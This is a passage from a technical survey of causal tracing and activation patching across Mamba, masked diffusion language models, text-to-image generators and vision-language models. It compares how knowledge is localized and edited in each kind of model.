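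ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so success hardly varied among the other layers, which may have left little for the tracing effect to explain. This probably accounts for some of the 94.7%, but not for the whole result. The researchers also tried MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, and changed the task to erasing a fact, strengthening it, or restoring the answer to the noisy prompt. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left room for another predictor, but the tracing effect still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the edit had to produce the right answer from a noisy subject, which is the condition used in causal tracing.

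Causal tracing helped to identify the last subject token, where ROME works best on average, and Hase and colleagues do not conclude that the method is useless. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit at one layer can override what other layers have added. On this view, tracing finds where a state carries the information during a run, which may not be where a change to the weights will have the desired effect, so a successful edit does not confirm the trace that suggested it. The experiments cover short English prompts and two models of at most 6 billion parameters, so larger models or other kinds of knowledge may behave differently.

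## Single models that are not ordinary transformers: Mamba and masked diffusion

GPT-2 XL is both a transformer and a single network, so experiments on it cannot show which property activation patching depends on. Mamba and masked diffusion language models help to separate the two. Mamba is a single network without attention, while a masked diffusion language model is a transformer that attends in both directions and generates text over many passes. In both, a researcher can read and overwrite every state, and there is no interface between modules, so if patching fails, the cause is the architecture or the way the model generates text.

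### Restoring states in Mamba

An attention block can use a separate vector for every earlier token, while a recurrent layer has a fixed-size memory that it updates at each new token. A fixed-size memory takes less space, but *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) points out that it loses information, because all earlier tokens have to fit into it.

Mamba is a stack of identical blocks, each of which does the work that a transformer divides between attention and MLP blocks. A block adds its output o to the residual stream:

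h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + o(i, l)

o(i, l) = W_o (s(i, l) ⊗ g(i, l))

The symbol ⊗ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The vector s carries information from earlier tokens. The block computes it by applying a matrix W_a, then a short convolution that mixes each token with the three before it, then the recurrent memory. The vector g is a gate that the block computes from the current token alone, using a matrix W_g.

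In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) carried out the clean, corrupted and patched runs on Mamba-2.8b and on Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. They corrupted each prompt by replacing its subject, for example changing "Michael Jordan" to "Pelé" in "Michael Jordan professionally played", and divided each indirect effect by the total effect. Across 400 facts, restoring the residual stream had strong effects in the same two regions as in GPT-2 XL. These were the early and middle layers at the last subject token, and the later layers at the last prompt token. The effect shifted abruptly from the first region to the second at about layer 46.

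Mamba's finer components were harder to match to a transformer's. Restoring s across ten layers had a strong effect only at the end of the prompt, much like attention in GPT models. But no component resembled a transformer's MLP blocks, which have a strong effect at the subject and little at the end. Restoring g had more effect at the subject than at the end, but the effect was very weak, and restoring o had strong effects at both.

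Sen Sharma and colleagues then repeated the frozen-MLP experiment with Mamba's components. They restored a clean state while freezing s, g or o at its corrupted values. At the last subject token, freezing any of the three reduced the effect of restoring layers below about 27, and freezing o reduced it most. Since freezing o also cuts off s and g, that order is unsurprising. To isolate W_o, they subtracted the separate effects of s and g from the effect of o, but the multiplication in the block makes this unreliable. Let s and g be the corrupted values, and Δs and Δg the changes that restore the clean ones. Restoring both changes the product by

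Δs ⊗ g + s ⊗ Δg + Δs ⊗ Δg

Restoring s alone produces the first term, and restoring g alone produces the second. The third appears only when both are clean, and the subtraction attributes it to W_o. The separability assumption therefore fails inside every Mamba block because of how the block is designed.

In transformers, ROME edits an MLP weight matrix. Mamba has no MLP blocks, so the researchers tried editing W_a, W_g and W_o at each layer, using 2,000 false facts. All three gave high scores across a range of early and middle layers, and W_o gave the best. Edits to W_g suddenly became less effective at some middle layers, although the trace could have suggested editing W_g because the effect of g is mostly at the subject. The trace was an imperfect guide to where to edit, as Hase and colleagues also found in transformers.

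Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that reading from left to right produces the shared pattern, because a model can't recognize the whole subject until the end of its name. They tested only one Mamba model, so this is a hypothesis.

### Blocking information between two tokens

In a transformer, a researcher can test whether token q uses information from an earlier token k by setting an attention head's score from q to k to minus infinity. The attention weight then becomes zero, so that head can no longer move information directly from k to q.

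Mamba has no such score. Its memory update is linear, so Sen Sharma and colleagues could calculate how much the memory input at token k contributed to s at token q, and they subtracted that amount. The model could often still use information from token k because the convolution had already mixed it into the next three inputs to the memory. A nonlinear function follows the convolution, so token k's remaining contribution is hard to separate out.

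As a substitute, they replaced the vector that enters the convolution at token k with its average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. This stops token k from passing information through that block to any later token, not just to q. They did this for 700 facts, in windows of ten layers. Blocking the words outside the subject in early to middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to half. Blocking the subject did the most damage in the earliest layers, where the model has to combine the parts of a name, and again in layers 43–48, where information about the subject apparently moves to later tokens.

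This resembles the information flow that other researchers found in GPT models. But it does not show that information moves directly from the subject to the last token, because the substitute also affects every token in between. An average vector may also be unlike any that the block normally receives, so it is uncertain whether the block can process it normally.

### Patching the recurrent memory

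Recurrent models also have a memory that can be patched, which transformers lack. *Towards Universality* (2024) tested this in a Mamba model on an induction task, in which A is followed by B and the model should predict B when A appears again. It used path patching to replace one layer's memory just before the second A, without letting the change spread through other layers' memories. Layer 17 had the largest effect, layer 20 a smaller one, and most others almost none. Within layer 17, the convolution's output mattered at the token after the first B, where it can still supply information about B.

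Hybrid models combine recurrent layers with attention layers. *The Key Handoff* (2026) studies hybrids in which two to eight recurrent layers come after the last attention layer. Its experiments replaced the memories of these recurrent layers, which changes what the model has stored under each key but not the query it uses to look something up. The paper reports that in four hybrids, these layers can retrieve a stored association from their own memory. In normal operation, though, the last attention layer has already put the right answer several logits ahead. The memory can therefore change the odds without changing the answer, and an experiment that counted only changed answers could miss its effect.

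*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports patching results for groups of dimensions in Mamba. The best groups scored 0.72 for necessity and 0.58 for sufficiency, which the paper interprets as evidence that several circuits cooperate. Selecting only part of a single circuit could give similar scores, so the scores do not establish how distributed the computation is.

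### Tracing a masked diffusion model

Developers train a masked diffusion language model by hiding a random share of the tokens in a text and having the model predict them from the rest. To generate text, the model starts with a row of mask tokens. In each pass, it predicts a token for every masked position but fills in only some of them, usually those where its prediction has the highest probability. The others stay masked for later passes.

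Because attention runs in both directions, the position of "Space" in "Space Needle" can receive information from "Needle". The model can therefore recognize the subject at a position before the last token of the name, so there is less reason to expect recall to be concentrated at that last token.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two diffusion models with ordinary ones of the same depth and similar size: LLaDA-8B with LLaMA-3-8B, and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B, whose weights were used to initialize Dream. They used the noise from the original trace and facts with one-token answers that each model got right. For the diffusion models, they added eight mask tokens to the prompt and measured the probability of the answer at the first one. They chose eight to make the input resemble normal generation, since the number of masks can affect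 the states at the subject. They restored hidden states one at a time, and MLP or attention outputs in windows of ten layers. They expressed each fact's indirect effect as a percentage of its total effect, then averaged over facts.

Both diffusion models had the familiar early site, in the MLP blocks of early to middle layers at the last subject token. Gradient-based attribution and switching off MLP blocks ranked the layers in nearly the same order as tracing (rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98). In three further pairs of models, the early effect was again within the subject, although in one small diffusion model it was strongest at the first subject token.

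The peaks were lower in the diffusion models. To check whether lower confidence explained this, Park and Jo compared only facts with similar clean probabilities. LLaDA's peak was still only 18–57% as high as LLaMA's, and Dream's was 41–72% as high as Qwen's. Even for facts with a clean probability above 0.9, the normalized effect peaked at 49% in LLaDA and 86% in LLaMA. Park and Jo conclude that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions.

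The lower peak is well supported, but it may have another explanation. Recall could depend on a few neighbouring states that help only when restored together, and scores would then be low because denoising leaves out the interaction effect.

### The same site with different contents

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) uses mask tokens instead of noise to corrupt the input. The clean run masks only the answer, and the corrupted run also masks the subject. Diffusion models process masks constantly, so this corruption is less likely than noise to create abnormal states.

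Restoring ten layers at a time across the subject's tokens in LLaDA produced peaks in layers 0–8 and 18–25. When layers were restored singly, only attention in layer 0 had a large effect, about 0.23 on a scale where 1 is full recovery. No single MLP block exceeded about 0.03, but restoring MLP blocks 1–8 together gave 0.781. The ten-layer window in Park and Jo's experiment may likewise have combined many small contributions.

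Restoring complete states at the subject's tokens in layers 0–8 gave a recovery of 0.936. This is weak evidence about where recall happens, because the two inputs differ only at those tokens, and restoring all of them near the start undoes almost the whole corruption. In a more informative test, Guo and colleagues restored the early layers but held the subject's states in layers 18–25 at their corrupted values, and recovery fell from 0.946 to 0.019. The information was therefore still at the subject's tokens at layer 18 and had not yet moved to the mask where the answer would appear.

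They also restricted what the subject's tokens could attend to in layer 0. Letting them attend only to the words that express the relation, such as "is in downtown", kept 84% of that layer's effect, while letting them attend only to the other subject tokens kept 21%. In GPT-2 XL, the subject's tokens cannot attend to later words. So although the traces of the two kinds of model peak in similar places, the states there hold different information, because the state in LLaDA already combines the subject with the relation.

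### One pass out of many

Park and Jo traced a single pass because restoring states during the full denoising process would mix the contributions of different passes. If the answer has one token and the prompt has one mask, a single pass is the whole process. With eight masks, the model may fill in another position first and then predict the answer from the changed text. A single-pass trace does not show which pass determines the answer, whether the effect of a restored state lasts, or how recall works once part of the answer is visible.

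Park and Jo's own editing experiments suggest that the last of these matters. They adapted MEMIT, which edits several layers, and optimized each edit with the whole answer masked. The table shows how often the edited model produced the complete new answer, for answers of one to four tokens.

| Model | Type | One token | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | diffusion | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
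| LLaMA | ordinary | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Dream | diffusion | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Qwen | ordinary | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

They then took the edits after which LLaDA predicted every token correctly from a fully masked answer, and revealed the first correct token. In 33–53% of cases, depending on answer length, at least one remaining prediction became wrong. Including partly filled answers in the optimization raised LLaDA's success on four-token answers to 0.73. The same number of extra optimization steps with only fully masked answers raised it to 0.39, so most of the improvement came from the partly filled answers.

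In *TimeROME-DLM*, Yao, Song and colleagues (2026) added noise to the subject in every pass, restored a clean state at one layer in one pass, and measured the change in the log-probability of the answer in later passes. In LLaDA, with eight passes, the effect was strongest when the restored state was in layers 8–19 of the second or third pass.

Yao and colleagues found little effect from MLP outputs alone and argue that the early MLP site disappears in diffusion models. Their evidence does not rule out the site, because they patched one layer at a time and Park and Jo needed a ten-layer window to detect it. The map also averages over only eight facts. Its effects may be concentrated in early passes partly because restoring the subject cannot change an answer the model has already filled in.

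Their editing results do not settle the question either. Applying the edit in every pass lowered the log-probability of the facts they wanted to remove by 83, compared with 32 when applied in only one early pass. But the stronger edit also lowered the log-probability of facts they wanted to keep by about 54, so it was far from specific to the targeted facts.

Tracing across passes can also violate the alignment assumption. After the first pass, the clean and corrupted runs may have filled in different positions or chosen different words, so the same layer, token and pass can refer to states computed from different texts. Forcing both runs to fill in the same tokens would fix this, but the experiment would no longer measure how a patch changes what the model writes next.

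Looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, raise a similar problem. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) warns that swapping a whole state between passes may transfer the stage the computation has reached as well as its content. It suggests predicting the specific result a swap should produce and checking for that result, since a drop in performance could simply mean that the swap damaged the computation.

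Researchers can avoid choosing a pass by intervening in all of them, as some do when they restore a layer at every step of image generation. *DLM-Scope* (2026) describes steering Dream by changing its internal states in every pass. Such experiments can show that a layer matters, but they can't identify the passes in which it does. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), a study of another diffusion language model, lists activation patching across passes as an open question.

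## Text-to-image generators: a text encoder and an image network

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion also build their output over many passes, but they are pipelines. Stable Diffusion has three modules.

1. The text encoder turns the caption into a sequence of vectors, the text embedding. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use the text half of CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors.
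2. The image network starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of a few dozen steps. It works on a compressed form of the picture called the latent. In Stable Diffusion this network is a U-Net, which passes the latent through a series of down-blocks, a mid-block and a series of up-blocks.
3. The decoder turns the finished latent into pixels.

The U-Net reads the caption through cross-attention layers. If h stands for the image's vectors at such a layer and e for the text embedding, the layer computes

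Q = hW_Q, K = eW_K, V = eW_V

output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

For each position in the image, the layer compares a query (a row of Q) with the key of every text token (the rows of K) and outputs a mixture of the tokens' value vectors, weighted by how well each key matches the query. Here d is the number of entries in a query. Stable Diffusion v1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, and all of them receive the same e at every step, so the U-Net uses the embedding 800 times in a 50-step generation.

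The caption affects the image only through the text embedding, so its information cannot bypass the text encoder as a whole. Inside the U-Net, each cross-attention layer can be bypassed because the other 15 also receive the embedding.

At every step the network also makes two predictions of the noise, one with the caption and one without, and exaggerates the difference between them:

ε̂ = ε(z, c) + α (ε(z, c) − ε(z))

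Here z is the latent, c the text embedding and α the strength of this guidance. An experimenter must therefore choose whether to patch one prediction or both. The starting noise is random, but it can be reused in every run, and the steps and layers of two runs then line up without further work.

### Tracing Stable Diffusion

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted causal tracing to Stable Diffusion v1.4. They wrote 56 to 560 captions each for objects ("a photo of a vase in a room"), artistic styles, colours and actions. They left out viewpoints and numbers of objects because the model often gets these wrong even in a clean run, and then there is no correct output to restore.

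In the corrupted run, they added Gaussian noise to the word embedding of the phrase under study, such as "Van Gogh". In the patched run, they restored one U-Net layer's activations from the clean run at every denoising step. They repeated this for each of the U-Net's 70 layers, which comprise 16 cross-attention layers, 16 self-attention layers that move information between parts of the image, 16 feedforward layers, and 22 ResNet blocks that process the image by convolution.

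A picture has no counterpart to the probability of "Seattle", so the researchers used CLIP-Score, the similarity that a CLIP model computes between a picture and a caption. They define the indirect effect of a layer as

|CLIP-Score(restored image) − CLIP-Score(corrupted image)|

The second term is the same for every layer, so they ranked layers by the first term alone. To decide which layers counted as causal, they asked people whether the restored images matched their captions, using ten captions per attribute. They kept the layers that passed for all ten, averaged each layer's CLIP-Score, and took the lowest average as the cutoff for the full set of captions.

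Causal layers were spread across the U-Net, most densely in the up-blocks, and differed between attributes. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colours or actions. A ResNet block in the second down-block restored objects, and a feedforward layer in the same down-block restored colours. The cross-attention layer in the mid-block restored actions, an exception to the statement in Basu and colleagues' introduction that cross-attention layers are not causally important.

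### One state in the text encoder

The results for the text encoder were much simpler. The encoder has 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer and an MLP layer, and like GPT it lets a token attend only to earlier ones. For all four attributes, Basu and colleagues found a single causal state, the output of the first self-attention layer at the subject's last token. They found the same state in Stable Diffusion v2.1, which has a larger CLIP encoder.

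The token is the same as in GPT-2 XL, but there the effect peaked in the middle layers and depended on the MLP blocks. The researchers take the difference as evidence that the two kinds of model store knowledge differently. But part of the difference may come from the position of the site. The first self-attention layer comes immediately after the corruption, so restoring its output repairs the damage before it has spread far. By the fourth layer, later tokens in the caption have already attended to the noisy subject several times, and the U-Net uses those tokens too, so restoring the subject alone doesn't undo the damage to them. This explanation is an inference from the architecture. If it is right, the trace shows where restoring one token still works, and is weaker evidence of where the encoder keeps its knowledge of Van Gogh.

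For editing, that may be all a researcher needs. Basu and colleagues built a method called Diff-QuickFix that changes only the output matrix W of the first self-attention layer. For each concept they take a caption to change and a caption to replace it with, such as "R2D2" and "robot". The key k_i is the vector that W receives at the last subject token of the first caption, and the value v_i is what the original matrix W′ outputs for the second. They then minimize

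Σ ‖Wk_i − v_i‖² + λ‖W − W′‖²

The solution needs no training:

W = (λW′ + Σ v_i k_iᵀ)(λI + Σ k_i k_iᵀ)⁻¹

ROME forces the new matrix to map k exactly to v. Diff-QuickFix instead uses λ to balance the new mapping against staying close to W′.

The researchers report that an edit takes less than a second and is 1,000 times faster than fine-tuning the U-Net. After they edited the encoder to associate "the president of the United States" with Joe Biden instead of Donald Trump, the pictures' CLIP-Score fell from 0.28 to 0.23 for the old answer and rose from 0.22 to 0.29 for the new one. Removing the styles of 50 artists at once lowered the score for the artists' names from 0.29 to 0.21. The same edit in any later self-attention layer of the encoder did not work as intended, so the trace predicted where to edit much better than it did in Hase and colleagues' experiments on GPT-J.

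The edit changes the image that a name produces, but the U-Net can still draw the original subject or style. When the researchers replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, prompts about the scenery of Paris still produced the tower. After they removed Van Gogh's style, the prompt "Starry Night painting" still produced it.

### Two encoders, or a different one

In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024), a partly overlapping team repeated the trace on newer models. Two of them, SD-XL and DeepFloyd, lacked the single state in the text encoder. SD-XL passes the caption through two CLIP-type encoders, and DeepFloyd uses T5, a language model whose encoder attends in both directions. The U-Nets also differed, with only about 5% of the layers causal in SD-XL and no layer having a strong effect in DeepFloyd.

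The researchers conclude that a single state appears only when a model uses a CLIP encoder by itself. They do not test why. In SD-XL, a likely cause is that each encoder bypasses the other. If the experimenter corrupts both, restoring a state in one leaves the other's vectors damaged, which would be a failure of separability. If the experimenter corrupts only one, the other still supplies the caption, so the corruption would be incomplete. In T5, as in a masked diffusion model, attention runs in both directions, so no single token has to carry the subject. Basu and colleagues make a similar point about T5 to explain why editing DeepFloyd failed, and it probably applies to the trace too.

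### Giving a few layers a different prompt

The 2024 study introduced LocoGen to find locations that causal tracing missed. LocoGen leaves the text encoder unchanged and changes the text input to some of the U-Net's cross-attention layers. For the style of Van Gogh, it works as follows.

1. Write pairs of prompts with and without the attribute, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh" and "a painting". Compute the text embedding of each.
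2. Choose a number m and take the first m adjacent cross-attention layers.
3. Generate an image in which these m layers receive the embedding without the attribute at every step, while all others receive the original one.
4. Compute the image's CLIP-Score with the original prompt, and average over the pairs. A low score suggests that the style has gone.
5. Move the window along by one layer and repeat. The window with the lowest average wins.
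6. Use the smallest m for which some window passes a chosen threshold.

The method is the same for objects, with "R2D2" replaced by "robot". For facts, the second prompt gives the updated answer, and the researchers look for the window with the highest score on that prompt. They consider only adjacent layers to keep the search small. SD-XL has 68 windows of three adjacent layers, but 54,740 ways to choose any three. The 70 layers counted here are only SD-XL's cross-attention layers, while the 2023 study counted all 70 layers of a smaller U-Net.

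The table shows the first layer of the window that Basu and colleagues found for each attribute.

| Model | Text encoder | Cross-attention layers | Window size | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | one CLIP | 16 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| OpenJourney | one CLIP | 16 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion v2.1 | one larger CLIP | 16 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SD-XL | two CLIP-type encoders | 70 | 3 to 5 | 45 | 15 | 45 |
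| DeepFloyd | T5 | 22 | 3 | depends on the prompt | depends on the prompt | depends on the prompt |

OpenJourney has the same architecture as v1.5 but was trained further on pictures from another generator, and its locations were the same. The researchers infer that the architecture matters more than the training data. In DeepFloyd, the location varied even within an attribute. Layer 12 controlled Van Gogh's style and layer 16 controlled Monet's, while a window starting at layer 6 controlled the British monarch and one starting at layer 12 controlled the American president. LocoGen can find a location for each DeepFloyd prompt, but the result does not carry over to other prompts.

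Five people checked 132 pairs of images from the four other models and rated how much the attribute had changed, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (as much as possible). The paper's headline figure of 92.58% is the share of ratings above 1. For facts, 86.67% of the ratings were 4 or 5, so the change was usually obvious. For styles, 37.50% were 4 or 5, which suggests that the chosen layers often weakened a style without removing it.

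The companion editing method, LocoEdit, rewrites the key and value matrices of the identified layers, using a closed-form solution much like that of Diff-QuickFix. On v1.5 it did better than Diff-QuickFix on facts and slightly worse on objects. In the same model, switching off 50 to 100 of the 1,280 neurons in the chosen layers also removed styles, though picture quality fell as more neurons were switched off. On DeepFloyd, LocoEdit produced meaningless images. It changes the mapping for only the last subject token, but in T5 later tokens also carry information about the subject.

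### Why cross-attention looked unimportant in one study and decisive in the other

The cross-attention layers seemed almost irrelevant in 2023, but a year later two of them were enough to remove a style. The 2024 paper explains the difference by saying that causal tracing measures indirect effects and LocoGen measures direct ones. This doesn't match Pearl's use of the terms, because LocoGen changes only what passes through the mediator (here the chosen layers), which Pearl would call an indirect effect. The two methods are easier to compare as denoising (causal tracing) and noising (LocoGen). LocoGen is also a form of path patching, because it gives the altered text to only a few receivers.

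The distinction matters here because many layers receive the same embedding. When an experimenter restores one cross-attention layer, the other 15 still receive the noisy embedding and push the picture away from the caption at every step. When LocoGen withholds "Van Gogh" from two layers, the other 14 still receive it. If the style appears only when several layers receive the name together, restoring one layer does not bring the style back, while withholding the name from two layers removes it. Both results would be correct, and the difference between them would be an interaction effect.

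Neither paper tests this explanation, and their experiments also differ in other ways. LocoGen changes the input of two to five layers by swapping the prompt, while the other method adds noise and restores the output of a single layer. To isolate the cause, a researcher could reverse LocoGen by giving the Van Gogh embedding only to layers 8 and 9 and the embedding of "a painting" to every other layer. If the image then lacked Van Gogh's style, layers 8 and 9 would be necessary for the style but not sufficient.

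An experiment in the 2023 appendix suggests that the noisy embedding cannot be the whole explanation. Basu and colleagues replaced the entire text embedding with noise in all cross-attention layers after the restored site. In the examples they show, restoring one ResNet block still brought back the right object. A restored layer can therefore override the effect of the noisy text embedding in later layers, so something must distinguish this block from a cross-attention layer.

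Restored cross-attention outputs and restored ResNet activations contain different things. The output of a cross-attention layer is a mixture of text vectors, and the picture affects only the weights of the mixture. A ResNet block processes the picture itself, which already has a vase in it after the first few steps of the clean run. Copying the block's activations at every later step may therefore just copy the vase. This possibility is compatible with Basu and colleagues' view that such activations are signatures of a visual attribute that can replace the caption. But it weakens their further claim that the block stores knowledge about the attribute, because the activations can contain a vase that the block didn't supply. Restoring the block's activations only in the first steps, before any object has formed, would be a better test of storage.

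LocoGen has the opposite limitation because it tests only cross-attention layers. It can find where the name "Van Gogh" enters the U-Net but not where the U-Net turns that name into brushstrokes. The two studies contradict each other less than their summaries suggest, because they partly tested for different things.

### Transformers in place of the U-Net

Many newer generators use a diffusion transformer instead of a U-Net. Some, such as PixArt-α and SANA, keep cross-attention, so the text embedding remains a fixed interface. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use joint attention instead. *Untwisting RoPE* (2026) describes how FLUX places image and text tokens in one sequence, where they exchange information in both directions at every layer. The text encoder's output is then only the starting value of a text stream that changes from block to block. Stable Diffusion 3 also has three text encoders,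 two CLIP models and a T5, according to *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025).

LocoGen can't be used in its original form on models with joint attention. Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) point out in *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* that a later joint-attention layer takes text vectors that earlier layers have already processed, so an experimenter can't use a fresh embedding there. They instead ran the model on a second prompt, saved the keys and values of the text tokens at one layer, and copied them into the same layer during the run on the first prompt. Because they replaced the whole set at once, the prompts didn't need to be the same length.

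Staniszewski and colleagues looked for the layers that determine the words written in a picture. Their two prompts differed in one word, as in "A sign that says" followed by different words, and they used text-recognition software to measure whether the second word appeared. Three of SD-XL's 70 cross-attention layers (55 to 57) had the strongest effects, as did one of DeepFloyd's 22 layers and one of Stable Diffusion 3's 24. The rest of the prompt did not affect the picture through these layers. When they patched in a prompt with a different word and a different scene, DeepFloyd's picture showed the new word but kept the old scene, with a similarity of 0.721 to the original description and 0.465 to the new one.

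The DeepFloyd result is surprising after LocoGen, because one layer worked for many words and settings. A T5 encoder evidently doesn't prevent a stable location. Written words may be easier to localize than styles or facts, since the prompt spells out exactly what should appear and the model doesn't have to recall anything about it.

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, looked for styles, celebrities, landmarks, animals, copyrighted characters and unsafe content in PixArt-α, SANA and FLUX. They avoided a separate run for every window of layers by first ranking the blocks with a score from ordinary generations. For text token j and image token i, the score is

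‖ Σ_h attn(i, j, h) · v(j, h) W_o(h) ‖

This is the length of the vector that the text token adds to the image token, summed over the attention heads h. Here attn is the attention weight, v the token's value vector and W_o the head's output matrix. The researchers averaged this length over image tokens, prompts and starting noises, and selected the K blocks with the highest scores for the words of interest. A large contribution may not have a large effect on the picture, so they checked the selected blocks by noising, giving them a neutral prompt such as "a character walking through a desert" instead of "the Batman walking through a desert".

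In PixArt-α, they compared this ranking with a search over all windows of six neighbouring blocks. The best window lowered a measure of style similarity from 0.8481 to 0.7669, and the six top-ranked blocks lowered it to 0.7781. The ranking achieved about 86% of the best window's reduction with a twenty-eighth of the computation.

How concentrated the knowledge was depended on the model and the concept. It was in a narrow set of blocks in SANA and more spread out in PixArt-α. In FLUX, withholding the name from a few blocks affected characters, places and celebrities much more than animals. In PixArt-α, withholding it from four of the 28 blocks was enough to remove the style of about 80% of artists, but Picasso required six to eight blocks and Van Gogh about 12. LocoGen had needed only two of 16 layers for Van Gogh in Stable Diffusion v1.5, though with a different measure and cutoff. The check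 is weaker evidence when K is larger, because using a neutral prompt in 12 of 28 blocks would probably weaken many styles whichever blocks one chose.

For FLUX, Zarei and colleagues ran the model on both prompts and copied the text stream from the neutral run into the chosen blocks. The copied states may also contain image information. *Images Talk Back* (2026) separates the two directions of joint attention in Stable Diffusion 3, 3.5 and FLUX. It keeps the attention weights fixed and scales only what the image tokens add to the text tokens, or the reverse. A factor of zero cuts one direction and leaves the other unchanged. Without such a cut, a text state from the neutral run also contains information from the neutral picture, and patching it in may transfer some of that picture. The ResNet block presents the same difficulty, but here it affects the text side.

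*Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) copies the text stream of FLUX.2 after a given block into a new generation with an empty prompt, so the resulting image shows what the text tokens hold. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) patches the image side and leaves the text stream unchanged. It splits the first 21 blocks of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium into 1,375 components, such as the part of one attention head's output that comes from text, and replaces selected components at all 28 steps and in both predictions that guidance combines.

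Removing a block is a cruder test. *TexTailor* (2026) removed each block in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX and found that middle blocks generally mattered less than others. Removing block 18 in FLUX caused a sharp drop, but this may be where the model changes from separate weights for text and image to shared ones. If so, the drop could come from incompatibility between the remaining blocks rather than from the loss of special knowledge in block 18.

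Most of these experiments intervene at every step, so they cannot show when a site matters. *AttnRouter* (2026) varied which steps received the intervention in an image-editing task on a 60-block transformer. Injecting keys and values into the attention layers raised the overall score by 3.7% during the first seven steps and by 0.2% during the next seven. If the same holds for generation from a caption, patches in later steps add little to the result, though they can still copy parts of the finished picture.

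### CLIP-Score as a patching measure

Every result from the two studies by Basu and colleagues depends on CLIP-Score, which reduces a picture to a single number that is hard to interpret. Because the score covers the whole caption, a corrupted image for "a photo of a dog in a kitchen" will not score near zero if it still shows a kitchen. The 2023 study reports the restored image's score without subtracting the corrupted image's score. Its formula also takes the absolute value of the difference, so a layer that made the picture worse would count as having an effect. The human-rated cutoff guards against this, but it makes the number of "causal states" depend on ten captions per attribute.

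*Where To Look?* (2026), a study of image encoders, rescales image-text similarity with the usual recovery formula. The rescaled values can fall outside 0 to 1 when a patch changes the score by more than the corruption did. Rescaling also becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted scores are close, as they often are with CLIP-Score. In PixArt-α, for example, the most effective six-block window lowered CLIP-Score only from 0.2255 to 0.2023.

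A low score does not show why the picture no longer matches. For styles and objects, LocoGen picks the window with the lowest score, which could be one that ruined the whole image. Its test for facts is safer because the new answer has to appear. Staniszewski and colleagues address this problem by measuring both whether the new word is legible and how much the rest of the picture has changed. They chose text-recognition software that is not a vision-language model, because vision-language models tended to use the scene to guess words that were not in the picture.

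Combining two measures into one number can bring the problem back. *AttnRouter* adds a score for how well an edited image fits the new prompt to a score for how well it preserves the source image. Injecting into the first or last 15 blocks scored higher (0.489 and 0.507) than injecting into blocks 30 to 45 (0.403). On inspection, the higher-scoring images were near-copies of the source, so they did well on preservation but ignored the requested edit.

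CLIP-Score also works better for some attributes than others. Zarei and colleagues consider both CLIP-Score and a vision-language model's answers about the picture less reliable for style, and add a measure trained specifically to compare styles. For colour, shape and spatial relations, *TexTailor* found that CLIP-Score followed the same trend across blocks as its attribute-specific scores. CLIP-Score also calls for caution with early Stable Diffusion, whose text encoder is itself a CLIP model. The generator and the metric may share the same mistakes, and a picture that reflects a shared mistake would be counted as a successful restoration.

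## Vision-language models: an image encoder, a connector and a language model

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in text. It assigns a probability to its output, as GPT-2 XL does, so researchers don't need a substitute measure such as CLIP-Score. The input is harder to handle than the output. Most of these models have three modules: an image encoder, a connector and a language model.

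1. The image encoder cuts the picture into a grid of square patches and turns each patch into a vector. It is usually a vision transformer, in which attention runs in every direction, so the vector for one patch can take in information from the whole picture.
2. The connector converts these vectors into the format of the language model's token embeddings. Some connectors convert each vector separately, and others merge neighbouring ones.
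3. The language model receives the resulting image tokens in the same sequence as the words of the question and processes both in the same layers.

LLaVA-1.5 passes all 576 of its patches to the language model. InternVL3.5 turns 1,024 patches into 256 tokens, and Qwen2-VL merges each block of two by two patches. If p₁ to p₄ are the encoder's vectors for four neighbouring patches, the language model receives a single token

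t = f(p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄)

Restoring p₁ alone changes t, but no token in the language model corresponds to p₁. Positions in the clean and corrupted runs still match as long as both images have the same size. But a map of effects by position and layer, like the one Meng and colleagues drew for GPT-2 XL, needs a new set of positions after the connector. Restoring p₁ alone also makes t a blend of one clean patch and three corrupted ones, which may be unlike any token the language model was trained on.

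Some vision-language models don't follow this design. BLIP and Llama-3.2-Vision keep the image vectors outside the text sequence and bring them in through cross-attention. Gemma 4 12B has no encoder, only a linear projection from the picture into the language model. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) patched five models from four families in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* and had to write a separate adapter for each family.

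### The first trace, in BLIP

In *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) applied causal tracing to BLIP. BLIP's question encoder processes the question with cross-attention to the image vectors, and its answer decoder then generates one word. They used questions about colour, which BLIP answered correctly 80% of the time, compared with 26% for locations and 3% for counting. The counting score was low partly because BLIP writes numbers as digits, while the test set spells them out.

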